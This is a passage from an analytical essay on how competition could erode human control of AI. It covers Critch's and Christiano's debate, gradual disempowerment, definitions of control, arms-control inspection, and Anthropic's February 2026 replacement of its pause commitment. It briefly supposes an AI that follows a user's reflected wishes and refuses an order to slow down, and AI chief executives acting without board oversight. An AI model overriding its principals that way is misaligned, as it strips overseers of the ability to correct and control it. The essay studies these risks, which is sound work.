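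Another of Critch's stories illustrates how human approval can fail as a safeguard. Two countries threaten to answer any attack with annihilation, and one country's warning system malfunctions. Everyone dies if the machines launch the weapons themselves, and requiring officers to launch them doesn't help, because the officers have orders to retaliate and believe the warning. Only someone as ready to doubt the warning as Stanislav Petrov was in 1983 would have made a difference.

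Christiano objected that a company with an obedient AI should not end up like the firms in Critch's main story. Its AI could automate as fully as any rival's and still pass the proceeds to shareholders, or warn them that the air was running out. Christiano considers an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners content from day to day while taking away what they need.

Critch answered with a scenario in which a company's board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same, though each wishes the others would stop.

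This lock-in to machine speed can turn a small flaw into a large one. If the AI misjudges the board's wishes once in 10,000 decisions and makes 100 decisions between meetings, the board has something to correct at about one meeting in a hundred. If it makes a million decisions without a meeting, it misjudges about 100 of them. The harm depends on whether anyone can undo these mistakes later, as Wikipedia's volunteers could undo vandalism. The pressure to skip meetings depends on how long they take, since a company would hardly lose its market over a check that takes two days a year.

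Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument beyond firms and armies. Markets and governments serve people partly because people shop and vote, and partly because markets and governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and automated police would not refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't. They think society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system met its own goals.

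The nearest thing to evidence for this comes from states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. The prediction about oversight held in only some of the contests described earlier. Traders could not keep a person in the loop, but Cloudflare now releases most of its changes in stages and is still in business, and health insurers had time for a professional to review every denial. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the drift, for example by tracking the share of major decisions at large companies made mainly by AI systems.

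Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. Countries in earlier arms races risked being overtaken or starting a war. A race to build AI far more intelligent than people adds the risk that everybody loses control of it, because competitors have reason to neglect safety. Competition would then undermine the assumption that AI does what it is asked, and the argument would no longer depend on that assumption. Rendall and colleagues also note that China does not yet appear set on such a race, so the United States might provoke the race it fears losing.

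### What people would have to lose

Humanity could lose a usable off switch and still be far from powerless. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person can have control at one level but not another. A captain who sets the ship's gun to automatic gives up control of each shot, but still sets the goal of the ship's survival and can choose a different mode tomorrow. A bank's staff cannot screen each payment, but they have days to correct the model that does.

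Chin and colleagues argue that control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and subordinate systems whose goals fit the main one. People can lose control because they have too little time to react. They can also lose it without any AI gaining it, because machines disrupt something they relied on.

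This definition makes the argument harder to prove, because its supporters have to show both that people could not switch the machines off and that they could no longer change what the machines are for. A mail provider, for example, is locked into spam filtering, but its customers can still write to whomever they like.

### Keeping a share

In his best-known argument for optimism, Christiano accepts lock-in but denies that people must lose anything important as a result. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is named after a game theory proof in which one player copies the other's winning strategy. Christiano assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could also do with the help of aligned AI. The influence has to be flexible, meaning people can decide later how to use it.

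If a rival AI finds an investment that doubles its money, people's AI can buy the same investment, and both sides keep their shares of the world's wealth. People fall behind only because they spend some of their income on living. If rivals reinvest 99 percent of their income and grow 10,000-fold, someone who earns the same return but reinvests a share s grows by a factor of

10,000^(s/0.99)

The table applies this formula to an owner too small to affect the total.

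| Income reinvested | Growth | Share of world wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

Christiano used a similar example against Critch, and expects that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a tiny part of such an economy, so people could reinvest nearly everything. They could not switch their AI off without falling behind, but they would still decide how to use the wealth. Critch replied that firms that aimed only to grow might get far ahead in the early years, before the others could catch up.

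The assumption also fits investment better than conflict. An investor with slightly lower returns ends up slightly poorer, but a slightly slower trading firm loses the whole race, and a ship with slightly slower defences gets hit. The assumption also doesn't help people who have nothing to invest. If wages disappear, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people who lived on them will still have the same near-zero share of the world's capital.

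Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. An AI that defers to its user also has to respect the user's mistakes, so the more faithfully it obeys, the worse it competes with a rival AI that defers to no one and can plan without those mistakes.

Christiano answered that the user could give a broader instruction than "start a car company", such as to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai suspected him of relying on narrow preferences when he argued that the AI was safe and on broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano then explained that he meant the preferences a person would have after careful reflection. Another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that such reflection would change people's minds about many things, so the present user might well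 be unhappy with what the AI did.

The objection affects whether people could take back control, because an AI that follows someone's considered wishes might refuse an order to slow down if it predicts that the person would regret it. The AI may be right, but the person would not feel in control. Christiano also concedes that people may hand their resources to unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

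### Machines that negotiate a truce

Armies struggle to agree on a slowdown partly because inspectors who checked a weapon's software would learn how to defeat the weapon. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could, in principle, read the software, report only whether a person has to approve each shot, and erase everything else.

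In the automation game, such a commitment would remove the temptation to automate first. If each side's system stays manual exactly as long as the other's does, a side can get 10 or 7, but not the 12 for automating alone.

Aligned AI could also tell leaders the truth about the danger. In the debate over Critch's stories, Carl Shulman argued that a few governments have enough power to restrain companies and bargain with one another. If honest and capable AI advisers warned these governments that the race might kill everybody, they would have the same reason for restraint as nuclear powers have had. Critch was less hopeful, and in 2021 he guessed that there was at least a 10 percent chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out.

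Another participant described how honest AI advisers could still lead to disaster. Leaders see AI do well at many tasks and assume it is equally good at military crises. It sincerely advises them to threaten instant retaliation, they agree, and a war begins that moves too fast for them to stop. Shulman replied that an AI good enough for leaders to trust with such weapons should be able to foresee this.

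The hope for negotiation rests on conjecture. Each side would have to know that the weapon was running the same software its inspector had read, but a crew can change modes within seconds. A country with a weaker AI might also sign a worse treaty without realising it. Similarly, people with weaker agents in Anthropic's trading experiment got worse prices and hardly noticed.

### Rules written in advance

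In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI without either approving its every action or simply trusting it. They draw on safety engineering in other industries and recommend audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdowns. They also expect careless companies to suffer for their accidents, as some makers of self-driving cars have.

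People already govern several fast contests by letting machines act at their own speed within limits that people had time to discuss. Examples include trading halts, batch auctions, payment holds and US limits on where and when autonomous weapons may operate.

Rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, as when the frigate Jarrett's automatic gun hit an American battleship. Competition can also weaken rules. South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges dropped a voluntary delay that protected their customers, and in Critch's story countries do the same to attract business. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies could use their growing profits to lobby for weaker rules, and that AI might draft laws too complex for citizens to understand.

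Even so, more evidence supports this reply than supports the hopes for AI negotiators or for a share of future wealth. Most of that evidence comes from markets and banks, where one authority could impose rules on all the competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay.

### A promise to pause

AI development is a similar contest, although it moves over months rather than milliseconds. A developer can stop training a model at any time, but its rivals would carry on.

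In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that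 no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A long laboratory trial on biological risks was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could implement some future safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged it currently impossible to protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

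Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because it included a footnote, cited by Williams and Freund and broadened in the policy's second version, that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections, and its commitments to delay a highly capable model now depend on what its competitors do.

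| Situation | Anthropic's commitment, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Delay as needed until it matches them |
| A close race in which some competitors lack strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic would therefore wait when it would lose little by waiting. Tit for tat starts with cooperation, but under this policy, a developer in a close race first wants proof that the others are cooperating. If every developer adopted the same policy, they could all follow it and keep racing.

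The episode is weak evidence that a pause would have failed. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and since it never paused, nobody saw what harm a pause would do. A company that makes its money from new models also has a motive to believe that pausing would be harmful. The episode is better evidence that a developer may give up a promise merely because it expects to lose by keeping it.

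Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They came to prefer an honest admission to a promise they had doubted Anthropic would keep. But they think a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

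Another difficulty with Anthropic's reasoning is that Anthropic is itself one of the competitors racing ahead, and each developer that stays in the race because of the others gives them the same reason to stay.

Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge every leading developer's safety arguments, and that countries harmonise their rules. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but a duty to publish does not require them to delay their work.
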